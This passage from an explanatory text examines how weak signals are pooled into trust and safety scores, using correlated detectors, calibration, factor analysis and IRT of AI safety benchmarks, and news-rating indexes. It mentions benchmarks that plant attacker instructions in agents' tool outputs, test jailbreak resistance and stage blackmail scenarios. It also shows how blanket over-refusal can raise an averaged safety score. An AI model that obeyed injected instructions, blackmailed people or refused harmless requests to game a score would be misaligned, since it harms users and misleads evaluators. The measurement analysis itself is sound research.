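Subtracting shared error can work better than averaging. The 74% ceiling assumes that all the detectors are equally good. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, a report on how teams detect faint signals, gives a formula for the best possible team when members differ in ability. Suppose that five detectors have a separation of 1.0, the other five have none, and all correlate at 0.3. A plain average ranks the articles correctly 72% of the time. The best weights reach 93% because they are negative for the five detectors with no separation. Those detectors respond to the shared error but not to manipulation, so subtracting their scores cancels part of that error. In the same way, a detector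 that measured only informality could improve a manipulation score.

Finding such weights requires good estimates of every separation and correlation. When Kohli weighted the AI judges by the correlations between their errors, the method closed 20.6% of the gap to independent voting on one benchmark but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

### What a flag means when manipulation is rare

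The figures above compare one manipulative article with one honest one. A reader who sees a warning needs to know the chance that the article is manipulative, which depends on the base rate. Suppose that 5% of articles are manipulative, so a collection of 10,000 contains 500 manipulative articles and 9,500 honest ones. The cut-off for a warning lies midway between the two groups' average scores.

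| Detectors, each with d = 0.5 | Combined separation | Ranks a random pair correctly | Manipulative articles flagged | Honest articles flagged | Share of flagged articles that are manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 64% | 299 | 3,812 | 7% |
| Ten, independent | 1.58 | 87% | 393 | 2,039 | 16% |
| Ten, correlated at 0.3 | 0.82 | 72% | 330 | 3,235 | 9% |
| No limit on number, correlated at 0.3 | 0.91 | 74% | 338 | 3,078 | 10% |

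Even with ten independent detectors, about five out of six warnings are about honest articles. A warning raises the probability of manipulation from 5% to 16%, so a reader who takes "flagged" to mean "probably manipulative" will usually be wrong.

The midway cut-off suits a collection that is half manipulative, but a stricter one makes more sense when manipulation is rare. At a base rate of 5%, the odds against manipulation are 19 to 1, so the combined likelihood ratio must exceed 19 before an article is more likely to be manipulative than not. If the makers raise the cut-off until it flags only 1% of honest articles, or 95 of them, the ten independent detectors flag 114 manipulative articles and miss 386, and 55% of their warnings are correct. With the same share of honest articles flagged, the ten correlated detectors flag only 33 manipulative articles, and 26% of their warnings are correct.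 Shared error does more damage here than in the ranking test because a strict cut-off relies on articles with extreme scores, and shared errors produce extreme scores on honest articles too.

### Counting the same evidence twice

To publish a probability instead of a raw score, a maker can add up the detectors' log likelihood ratios and apply Bayes' rule. This method is called *naive Bayes* when it treats the detectors as independent. If the detectors are correlated, it counts the same evidence more than once.

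If an article's ten values average 1.25 standard deviations above the honest average, each detector adds an average of 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5²/2 = 0.5 to the log likelihood ratio. The sum is 5, so the likelihood ratio is e⁵, or about 148. With prior odds of 19 to 1 against manipulation, the probability of manipulation is 89%. This calculation treats the detectors as independent. If they correlate at 0.3, the correct log likelihood ratio is 5 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 3.9 and the probability to 17%. With this correlation, about 190 of the 9,500 honest articles would average 1.25 or higher, and treating the detectors as independent would give each of them a probability of at least 89%.

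In this example the naive method still ranks the articles correctly, because it inflates every log ratio by the same factor. This helps explain why naive Bayes can classify well but estimate probabilities poorly. According to *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs*, naive Bayes probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 1, especially for text, where the effects of correlated words compound. Bennett's *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* gives evidence that they approach 0 or 1 exponentially as a document gets longer, since the method treats each additional word as new information. A long article could therefore get a more confident verdict than a short one merely because it repeats itself.

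The makers of a score can correct its probabilities afterwards if they have a set of labelled articles. One way is to sort those articles into groups by score and use the share of manipulative articles in each group as the probability for new articles that fall into it. Zadrozny and Elkan report success with simple methods like this in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*.

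When correlations are less regular, the order can also be wrong, and recalibration can't fix that. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which a method that assumes independence assigns near-certainty to the wrong label, even though it uses each judge's exact accuracy. They also prove that the method can get a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges it has, even when every judge is better than chance. In those situations the judges sometimes agree on the wrong answer, and the method treats their agreement as decisive.

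People make a milder version of this mistake. In Sorkin's experiments, participants used estimates from simulated teammates to help decide whether a display contained a signal. They gave slightly too much weight to groups of teammates who were individually better and agreed more with one another, even when the groups provided no more information overall.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The best weights depend on how accurate each detector is, but for manipulation there are usually no verified labels to measure accuracy against. We can still estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement between detectors if their errors are independent.

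The accuracy of three yes-or-no detectors can sometimes be estimated from how often they agree, without labelling any articles. Suppose that detectors A, B and C judge a collection that is half manipulative, that each is equally accurate on both kinds of article, and that their errors are independent. A detector's edge over guessing is 2p − 1, where p is the share of articles it gets right. For any two detectors, twice their rate of agreement, minus 1, equals the product of their edges. If A and B agree on 62% of articles, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%, the products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. A's edge squared is then 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so its edge is 0.6 and it is right 80% of the time. The same method gives 70% for B and 60% for C.

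Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general version of the problem for patient records, where several observers note the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method allows any number of observers and lets an observer be better at recognising one category than another. It alternates between two steps until the estimates settle. One step uses the current estimates of the observers' error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each case, and the other uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation of a program for combining crowd workers' answers, describes both steps.

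*Weak supervision* applies the idea to training data for machine learning. In the Snorkel system (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), users write small rules called labelling functions instead of labelling examples by hand. One rule might mark a sentence as a report of a side effect if "causes" appears between the names of a drug and a disease. Snorkel estimates the rules' accuracies from their agreements and disagreements, and combines their votes into a probability for each example. Weighting the votes this way improved the final model's performance by 5.81% over combining them without weights.

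The estimates go wrong when detectors share errors. Suppose that B and C share errors and so agree on 70% of articles instead of 54%, while their true accuracies stay the same. The formula now puts A at 63%, B at 95% and C at 72%. A, the best detector, ranks last because the formula treats the extra agreement between B and C as evidence that both are accurate. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules, of which five always vote together and are right 50% of the time, and five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates the first group's accuracy at 100% and the second group's at 50%.

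Snorkel therefore also searches for pairs of rules that agree more often than their accuracies explain, and includes those pairs in its model. Such pairs are common because users write variants of one rule, or rules that draw on overlapping databases. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) calls modelling these dependencies critical to recovering the true labels, but adds that some methods still assume independence.

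Results for AI judges are mixed. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on Kohli's main dataset (70.7% against 72.0%). On the dataset where it helped most, it closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that models that allow for dependence outperformed the classical methods at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

A bias shared by all the detectors is harder to deal with. These methods look for a hidden category that explains the detectors' votes, but the votes don't show what that category is. If ten detectors all respond more strongly to informality than to manipulation, the best-fitting categories may well be "informal" and "formal", and the method will report that the detectors are highly accurate when they are only accurate at telling those two apart. Only outside evidence, such as articles labelled by experts,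 can reveal the mistake. Snorkel's users are assumed to have a small labelled set of this kind for development and another for testing.

### Lie detection as a test case

Research on lying can test the theory because, in most experiments, researchers tell participants whether to lie and so know the right answer. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged statements without special training or aids. These judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which corresponds to a separation of only about 0.2. If 5% of statements were lies, an accusation from such a judge would be correct about 6% of the time.

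Hartwig and Bond concluded in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that their accuracy is low mainly because the cues themselves are weak. The cues that made people suspicious overlapped substantially with those that real liars gave off. People everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, according to Levine (2018), but Hartwig and Bond found that people's actual judgements had little to do with eye contact (a correlation of −.15) and much more to do with whether the speaker seemed incompetent (.59) or ambivalent (.49). An earlier review examined 158 possible cues and found most of them unrelated to lying.

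Combining cues does help. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, collected 144 samples in which researchers had predicted lying from two or more cues (10.57 on average), including what people said, how they sounded and how they moved. The combined prediction had a correlation of .52 with actual lying, against .43 for the strongest single cue. This raises the separation between lies and truths from about 0.95 to 1.22 standard deviations, equivalent to using 1.6 independent cues that are each as good as the best one. The comparison is rough and somewhat overstates the single cue's strength, because picking the strongest of several in each study favours cues that did well by luck.

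Studies that used more cues did not detect lies significantly better. The additional cues may mostly repeat the same information, or they may be worthless. Because different studies used different cues, comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

The .52 is also too high for new statements, because each research team chose the weights that best fitted its own statements, including their accidental features. Hartwig and Bond corrected for this with a formula based on the typical sample size and number of cues, and estimated a correlation of .42 for new statements. With a cut-off midway between liars and truth-tellers, a correlation of .42 means 67.86% of judgments would be correct, well above the 54% for unaided judges. If the base rate of lies were 5%, about 10% of flagged statements would be lies.

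They left out studies that had picked their cues by stepwise regression, because that procedure keeps whichever cues fit best and so overstates how predictable lying is. Masip's Spanish experiment with 78 storytellers appears to be in their list, with a correlation of only .18. Under the same model, that corresponds to about 57% correct, compared with 68% for selected LIWC categories.

### Whether fitted weights carry over

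The corrected figure of .42 comes from a formula, not from a test on new people. The formula assumes that the new statements resemble the old ones, so that only chance differences between samples reduce accuracy. A trust score can lose more accuracy than this when its makers fit the weights to, say, political news and then apply them to health advice or company emails.

Hartwig and Bond also found that lies were about equally detectable whether or not the liars were students, whether they spoke alone or in an interview, and whether or not they had a strong motive to be believed. The correlations for these subgroups all lay between .48 and .56. But the researchers in each study had fitted new weights to their own sample, so the results show only that some combination of cues works about equally well in each setting. The useful cues could be completely different from one setting to another.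 Hartwig and Bond mention other researchers' suggestion that high-stakes lies come with different cues, and say that their analysis did not address it. They also point out that fitting a statistical model requires many lies and truths told in similar situations, with the right answers known.

The evidence for text signals is more direct and less encouraging. Avilés Podgurski and colleagues tested 23 signals on two sets of web pages, and only two of the signals were clearly related to credibility in both sets. Weights fitted to one set would therefore have rewarded or penalised features that made no clear difference in the other.

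## Whether the parts measure one thing

Pooling weak signals helps only if they all respond to the property the score is meant to measure. If half of the article checker's detectors picked up manipulation and the other half picked up informality, their average would mix the two. Researchers can look for such mixtures without knowing any right answers, by studying how the components rise and fall together across many cases. They apply factor analysis to the component scores and item response theory to the answers to individual questions. Both methods come from psychological testing.

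### Factor analysis

The input is a table with one row for each case, such as an AI model, and one column for each component, such as a benchmark. The analyst computes the correlation between every pair of columns, then asks whether a few unobserved quantities, the *factors*, could have produced these correlations. With one factor, the equation for component i is the reflective equation from the article checker:

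xᵢ = λᵢf + eᵢ

Here f is the case's position on the factor, eᵢ is error, and λᵢ is the component's *loading*, or how strongly the component responds to the factor. If every variable except the error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two components should equal the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of .9, .8 and .7 should have correlations of .72, .63 and .56. A squared loading is the share of a component's variation that comes from the factor, so this factor explains (.81 + .64 + .49) / 3, or 65%, of the variance in the three benchmarks.

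One factor can't produce every pattern of correlations. Suppose benchmarks A and B correlate at .8, C and D correlate at .8, and every other pair correlates at .1. With one factor, the A–B correlation times the C–D correlation must equal the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, because both are products of the same four loadings. Here the first product is .64 and the second is .01, so the analyst needs at least two factors.

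Extra factors explain more variance even in random numbers, so analysts use other criteria to decide how many to keep. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the observed correlations are from those the factors imply, and by convention a value below 0.06 is a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a model in which nothing correlates, and 0.95 is the usual minimum. Parallel analysis repeats the calculation on random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors that explain more variance than their random counterparts.

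Kearns distinguishes *exploratory* analysis, in which the software estimates every loading, from *confirmatory* analysis, in which researchers set some loadings to zero beforehand because their theory links each component only to certain factors. In an exploratory analysis, people name the factors afterwards by looking at which components load on each.

### Item response theory

A pass rate treats every question alike. Item response theory (IRT) estimates how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a question is

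P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its *discrimination*. For a safety benchmark, "passing" means giving the answer that the benchmark counts as safe. Take a question with b = 0. If a = 2, a model with ability 1 passes 88% of the time and a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass on that question is much weaker evidence about the model. Questions that nearly every model passes tell researchers almost nothing about the differences between models.

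Researchers can also fit a version that gives each model several abilities instead of one. To compare the two versions, they hide some of the answers, fit each version to the rest and see which one better predicts the hidden answers.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both methods on 192 AI models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They collected one answer to each question from each model and scored it with the benchmark's own judge. They then used IRT to estimate one ability score for each model on each benchmark. The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every question.

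One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI of 0.88 was still below the usual minimum. Three explained 77% and reached a CFI of 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named them as follows:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which contain harmful requests, load at one end of this factor. OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that merely sound harmful, loads at the other, because models pass it by answering.
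- **Truthfulness.** This factor covers TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of .01).
- **Contextual harm.** This factor covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and correlates .65 with refusal strictness.

Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. A benchmark's description is therefore a poor guide to what it measures. The factor names only summarize the loadings, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge. Only AdvBench and Health-ORSC detect safe answers by matching strings of text, so what they have in common may partly be their scoring method.

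One factor is not enough, but the right number is less certain. A different version of parallel analysis kept two factors, and no solution had an RMSEA low enough to count as close fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted several abilities directly to the individual answers. Adding a second ability improved predictions of unseen models' answers about twice as much as adding a third. They treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion.

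### Averaging benchmarks that point in opposite directions

Across models, ability on HarmBench correlates .89 with ability on SORRY-Bench, but the two correlate −.77 and −.67 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. The three correlations average −.18. If OR-Bench-Hard is scored in reverse, so that refusing harmless requests raises the score, the two negative correlations become positive and the average is .78.

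Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how this affects a combined score. For each model, they chose 25 questions one at a time, then checked how well the answers reproduced the models' ranking on the full combination. In the table, 1 would be a perfect match.

| Benchmarks averaged | Mean correlation between them | Match between short-test and full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | .78 | .96 |
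| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | .58 | .91 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | .52 | .85 |
| All eight, unreversed | .10 | .79 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard, unreversed | −.18 | .79 |

The unreversed average is harder to estimate because its parts partly cancel. It also has a loophole. If h is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and b is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, the average of the three pass rates is roughly

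(2h + 1 − b) / 3

A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones scores 0.67. If its developer makes it more cautious about everything, it might refuse 90% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones. Its score would then rise to 0.73, even though it would refuse most harmless requests. A model that refuses every request also scores 0.67.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the three benchmarks agree, but the score then measures strictness, so the model that refuses everything gets full marks. Giving harmful and harmless requests equal weight works better for ranking safety. With the score (h + 1 − b) / 2, where h and b are the shares of harmful and harmless requests a model refuses, the model that refuses everything scores 0.50, the original model 0.70 and the more cautious one 0.65.

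### HELM Safety and "harmful refusal"

HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, tests models on five benchmarks and publishes the mean of their scores. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain such a score. Four of the five benchmarks plausibly target this tendency. On three of those, models pass between 92% and 94% of the questions on average, so these benchmarks add nearly the same amount to every model's mean. Only the fourth, HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, still separates the models enough to study.

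Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench questions. Their first validity test checked whether one ability is enough to predict which questions a model passes. They repeatedly hid a fifth of the results and scored the predictions of them by *log-loss*, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.69 for giving every outcome a probability of 50%.

| Abilities in the statistical model | Log-loss on hidden results |
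|---|---|
| One | 0.470 |
| One, with a minimum chance of passing for each question | 0.322 |
| Two to ten, with no question assigned to any ability beforehand | About 0.28 |
| Three: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, requests for copyrighted text | 0.258 |
| Seven, one for each subject area, such as cybercrime or misinformation | 0.255 |

The 0.470 makes the case against one ability look stronger than it is. A simpler version that assumes all questions discriminate equally well reached 0.330, so the more flexible one probably overfitted. The fair comparison is between 0.322, the best result with one ability, and 0.258. This difference raises the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 72% to 77%. The gain is modest, but it appeared in all five random splits of the data.

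The copyright questions are the clearest reason for the difference. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises a harmful request. Models' ability on the copyright questions correlated .451 with their ability on direct requests, while their abilities on direct requests and on scenarios correlated .785. Without the copyright questions, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

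Stewart and colleagues also tested for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when two groups with the same overall ability perform differently on a particular question. Suppose two models each pass 67% of HarmBench, but one does best on copyright and the other on chemical weapons. They will differ on every copyright question despite their equal overall scores. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall ability, the two companies' models still differed on 13 questions by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models on ability separately for direct, scenario and copyright questions, only one such question remained.

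This pattern fits the idea that the total mixes several abilities. But separate matching can also hide real differences between the companies, because Stewart and colleagues estimated each ability from the same questions they were testing. Models from one company also share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less evidence than 21 unrelated ones. The results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two AI judges score each answer and HELM averages their marks. The researchers counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect mark, and a different cut-off might have shown differences that this one hides.

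Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first gave each model a single HarmBench ability. To check this simplification, they let every question depend on several abilities, and again rejected the hypothesis of a single dimension. The audit of HELM suggests that even individual benchmarks mix several abilities.

### Safety scores that track capability

A set of benchmarks can have one strong factor and still not measure what its makers intended. Kearns describes a study of 591 AI models in which one factor explained 65.6% of the variance in general benchmark results. In Kearns's own data, the dominant factor appeared to reflect mainly model size, and it disappeared once the analysis accounted for size separately. Safety scores may have a similar problem if larger or better-trained models do well on them for reasons unrelated to safety.

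Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with four benchmarks for *agents*, AI models that act through software tools. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but only five completed the AgentDojo benchmark. The other three benchmarks test quite different things. R-Judge asks the model to label each record of an agent's past actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the output of the agent's tools. AgentHarm tells the agent to carry out harmful multi-step tasks.

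R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. It scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed more of the unsafe ones. F1 also depends on the base rate, so the same program would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model labels correctly, gives the program 0.5 whatever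 the base rate.

To measure capability, Wang and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. How far R-Judge tracked capability depended on which score they calculated from the same verdicts:

| Score on R-Judge | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | .76 | .62 |
| Balanced accuracy | .71 | .49 |
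| Share of safe records labelled correctly | .16 | .07 |

When a safety score correlates with capability, a ranking by F1 will look much like a ranking by general knowledge. The correlation does not make the score wrong, because a better-informed model may be better at recognising danger.

Less capable models can also gain an advantage, because AgentHarm's score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks, and the second-lowest GPQA score. It also labelled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records correctly, the lowest share of all. But Mistral-Nemo, which had the lowest GPQA score, got only 0.35 on AgentHarm, so a lack of ability does not guarantee a good score.

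Wang and colleagues also show how easily correlations from a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, the share of safe records labelled correctly on R-Judge had a correlation of −.64 with the AgentHarm score, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was .02. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was at least .5, positive or negative.

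Of the three, AgentHarm has the best evidence of measuring something separate from capability. After adjusting for the two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found that it correlated .72 with a test of whether models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round their safety training, though the plausible range was wide, from .17 to .97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so this is convergent validity for that one tendency. AgentHarm had no clear relation (.13) to whether a model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, which many people would also expect a general safety score to predict.

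### When raters agree

News ratings are better evidence of a single underlying quality. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news websites: NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, a panel of eight fact-checkers, the Iffy index of unreliable sites, and a collection of published lists that Lasser and colleagues had compiled. The raters used different criteria and scales, yet the correlations between sets ranged from .32 to .86.

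Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings of 11,520 sites by principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of their variation as possible. Unlike factor analysis, it does not separate out error. The first component captured 68.21% of the variance. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scored 1.00, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

Such agreement is evidence that the raters respond to something real that the sites differ in. If each organisation were merely expressing its own taste, their ratings would not line up this well. Averaging also reduces the influence of any one rater's quirks. The six sets are less independent than they look, however:

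- The Iffy index consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check had given a low credibility rating.
- Lasser and colleagues built their set from lists by other organisations.
- The combined analysis used 16 columns from the six sources, including the averages and minimums of other columns, so some sources counted several times.

Missing ratings also affected the 68.21% figure. Ad Fontes Media covered only 283 of the 11,520 sites in the data and the fact-checkers covered 60, so software predicted each missing rating from the others. Lin and colleagues generated several filled-in versions of the data and kept the one with the highest average correlation between raters, which favours agreement. The correlations between .32 and .86 came from the original ratings, so they do not have this problem.

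Raters also agree most easily about extreme cases. The fact-checkers' 60 sites were deliberately chosen to include mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and producers of fake news, and a wide range of quality tends to raise correlations. Ratings differed more for sites in the middle. For example, the left-leaning site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

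Organisations that work completely independently could still share a mistake. Suppose that 40% of the variation in each rating comes from the site's true accuracy, 30% from a preference all the raters share, such as one for a professional house style, and 30% from the rater's own errors. Any two raters will then correlate .70, just as they would if true accuracy accounted for 70% of the variation and they shared no preference. The average of very many raters would correlate only √(0.4 / 0.7) = .76 with true accuracy in the first case but perfectly in the second, and no one could tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias common to all the sources remains in their combined score.

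The overlap can grow when one composite score includes another, as in the later *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which cover 24,118 sites. Science Feedback, a nonprofit that organises fact-checking by scientists, converts every available rating for a site to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a plain average. It argues that pooling raters extends coverage and reduces the bias of any single method. But its inputs include the combined score from Lin and colleagues as well as Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, whose ratings are already part of that score. They also include a Czech list that draws partly on two other lists that Science Feedback counts separately.

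Some inputs are assumptions. All 892 websites from a ranking of leading universities get a 1, on the assumption that such universities publish credible information, and so do 6,246 websites of research centres. Science Feedback also mentions the possibility of giving less weight to raters who are usually far from the consensus. This would reduce the influence of careless raters, but also of a rater who was right when the others shared a mistake.

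The same project collected tens of thousands of web pages that fact-checkers had examined and used them to calculate a misinformation score for each of 1,571 sites, adjusted for their number of visitors. Comparing these scores with the organisations' ratings would test the ratings against outside evidence about particular published claims. The test would be imperfect, because fact-checkers choose which pages to examine and some of the rating organisations use fact-checks themselves. Science Feedback instead adds the page-based scores to the average as another input.

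### The reply that the index is formative

Makers of a safety average can answer the factor analyses by saying that they never claimed to measure one trait. If the index is formative, its parts define what safety means for this purpose and need not rise and fall together. Kruasom adds that agreement among the parts then doesn't show whether the score is valid.

Refusal benchmarks show why a trust score may need parts that don't rise and fall together. People want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and also to answer harmless ones. If models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, that is a good reason to include both in the score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got the most coherent combination they tested by reversing the score on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, but that combination rewards models for refusing them.

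*Comparing alternative methods of measuring cumulative risk based on multiple risk indicators*, a study of risks to children, uses a thought experiment by Bollen and Diamantopoulos to decide whether an index is formative. One imagines changing a part and considers whether the thing being measured would probably change too. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, the model becomes safer as the index defines safety, so the part is formative. If an editor adds a byline to the water-bill article, the article is just as manipulative, so the missing byline is at most a symptom. The makers of the article checker therefore can't defend it by calling its index formative unless they redefine manipulation as the presence of their ten features.

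The reply also fails for averages of news ratings. Averaging raters makes sense only if they are all judging the same thing, so low correlations between them would be a reason to doubt the average.

Makers who call an index formative have to defend its list of parts and its weights, because they can no longer cite agreement between the parts as support. Kruasom notes that changing the weights or the list changes what the score means, and that an explicit formula does not make the score valid. Relevant evidence includes whether the parts cover the whole construct, whether each part adds something the others don't, how much the results change when it is removed, and whether the total relates to outside measures as the theory predicts. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, likewise connects a formative score to other constructs in a nomological network, so the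 score can still fail a test against outside evidence.

In the HELM data, 100 of HarmBench's 398 questions are about copyright, 56 about chemical or biological harm and 25 about harassment. If the overall pass rate is a formative measure of safety, reproducing protected text counts almost twice as much as helping with chemical or biological weapons. Those weights could be defended, but only with a better reason than the number of questions available. Similarly, an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard gives refusing harmful requests twice the weight of answering harmless ones, only because two of the three benchmarks test refusal.

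Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators report abilities separately where the benchmarks separate them, justify the weights in any total, and check whether a new benchmark adds anything to the existing ones. This advice applies widely, since 61.2% of the 445 AI benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues defined what they measured as a composite of several parts. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately, but accept that combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single one is adequate. Anyone who combines measures for that reason is relying on the parts to agree, so they can't defend the score as formative if the parts disagree.

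## Weights and cut-offs, worked through on a news-rating service

Makers who call their index formative have to defend its weights, but the weights in the formula are often not the ones that determine which cases rank higher.

### Stated and effective weights

Take a composite C that is a weighted sum of several components, C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ. The *stated weight* of a component is the number w in the formula. Its *effective weight* is the share of the differences between scores that the component actually causes:

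effective weight of component i = wᵢ × cov(xᵢ, C) / var(C)

Here var(C) is the variance of the composite, which is its standard deviation squared. The covariance, cov(xᵢ, C), measures how far the component and the composite move together. The effective weights of all the components add up to 1. If the components are independent of one another, the formula shortens to

wᵢ²sᵢ² / (w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + wₖ²sₖ²)

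where s is a component's standard deviation, or spread.

Suppose that an index of news sites averages an accuracy score and a transparency score with weights of 0.5 each. Across the sites, accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points and transparency has one of 5. The two contribute 0.25 × 400 = 100 and 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 to the variance of the index, so accuracy has an effective weight of 94% and transparency has 6%. The index is nearly a ranking by accuracy, even though the stated weights are equal. Weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for transparency would make their contributions equal.

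If accuracy and transparency correlate at .5, their effective weights change again, to 86% and 14%, because part of accuracy's effect on the total is now shared with transparency.

Putting every component on the same spread, for example with z-scores, removes the first problem but not the second. Suppose three standardised components have equal stated weights, and two of them correlate at .8 while the third is unrelated to either. The two correlated components then have effective weights of 39% each, and the third has 22%. The makers could make the effective weights equal by using stated weights of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40.

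Often no such repair exists. In *Ratings and Rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) compared the stated and actual importance of components in six published indexes, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables. They define a component's importance slightly differently, as the average fall in the composite's variance if that component were held fixed. When the component and the composite have a straight-line relation, this equals their squared correlation. They found that in most cases, correlations between components prevent developers from achieving the stated importance with any set of non-negative weights.

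Two components that correlate at .9 show why. Suppose the makers want one to matter nine times as much as the other. Even if they give the lesser one a weight of zero, it still correlates at .9 with the total, so its importance (the squared correlation) is .81, against 1.00 for the other. The makers can publish a ratio of nine to one, but the actual ratio of importance can't exceed about five to four.

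### Equal weights

Equal weighting gives the most weight to whichever quality the makers have split into the most parts, even though it looks neutral. In the average where two of three benchmarks tested refusal, for example, refusal made up two-thirds of the score.

There is nevertheless a good argument for equal weights, which the psychologist Robyn Dawes made in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared weights fitted to data with cruder ones, including equal weights on standardised components. One data set used ten measures to predict graduate students' grades. Predictions from equal weights correlated .60 with the actual grades, while weights fitted to some of the students and then tested on others gave .57.

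Part of the explanation is that fitted weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample, which is why Hartwig and Bond had to lower their estimate for lie detection from .52 to .42. The other part is that when the components correlate positively, two weighted sums of them with positive weights will be nearly the same. For example, if ten standardised components all correlate at .3 and five of them get twice the weight of the others, the result correlates .99 with the equally weighted sum. If those five get five times the weight, the correlation is still .96.

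Dawes's result applies to trust scores only if their makers know whether each component should raise or lower the score. Equal weights do badly when some component deserves a negative weight, as with the five detectors that responded only to shared error in an earlier example. Dawes could also compare the weights against an outcome, such as grades, while the makers of a manipulation score have no such outcome.

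Even with a correlation of .96, many individual labels can change. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the cut-off is at the average, about 9% of sites switch labels when the weights change. The choice of weights therefore matters a good deal to a publisher whose site scores near the cut-off, even though it matters little for a correlation across thousands of websites.

### Compensation

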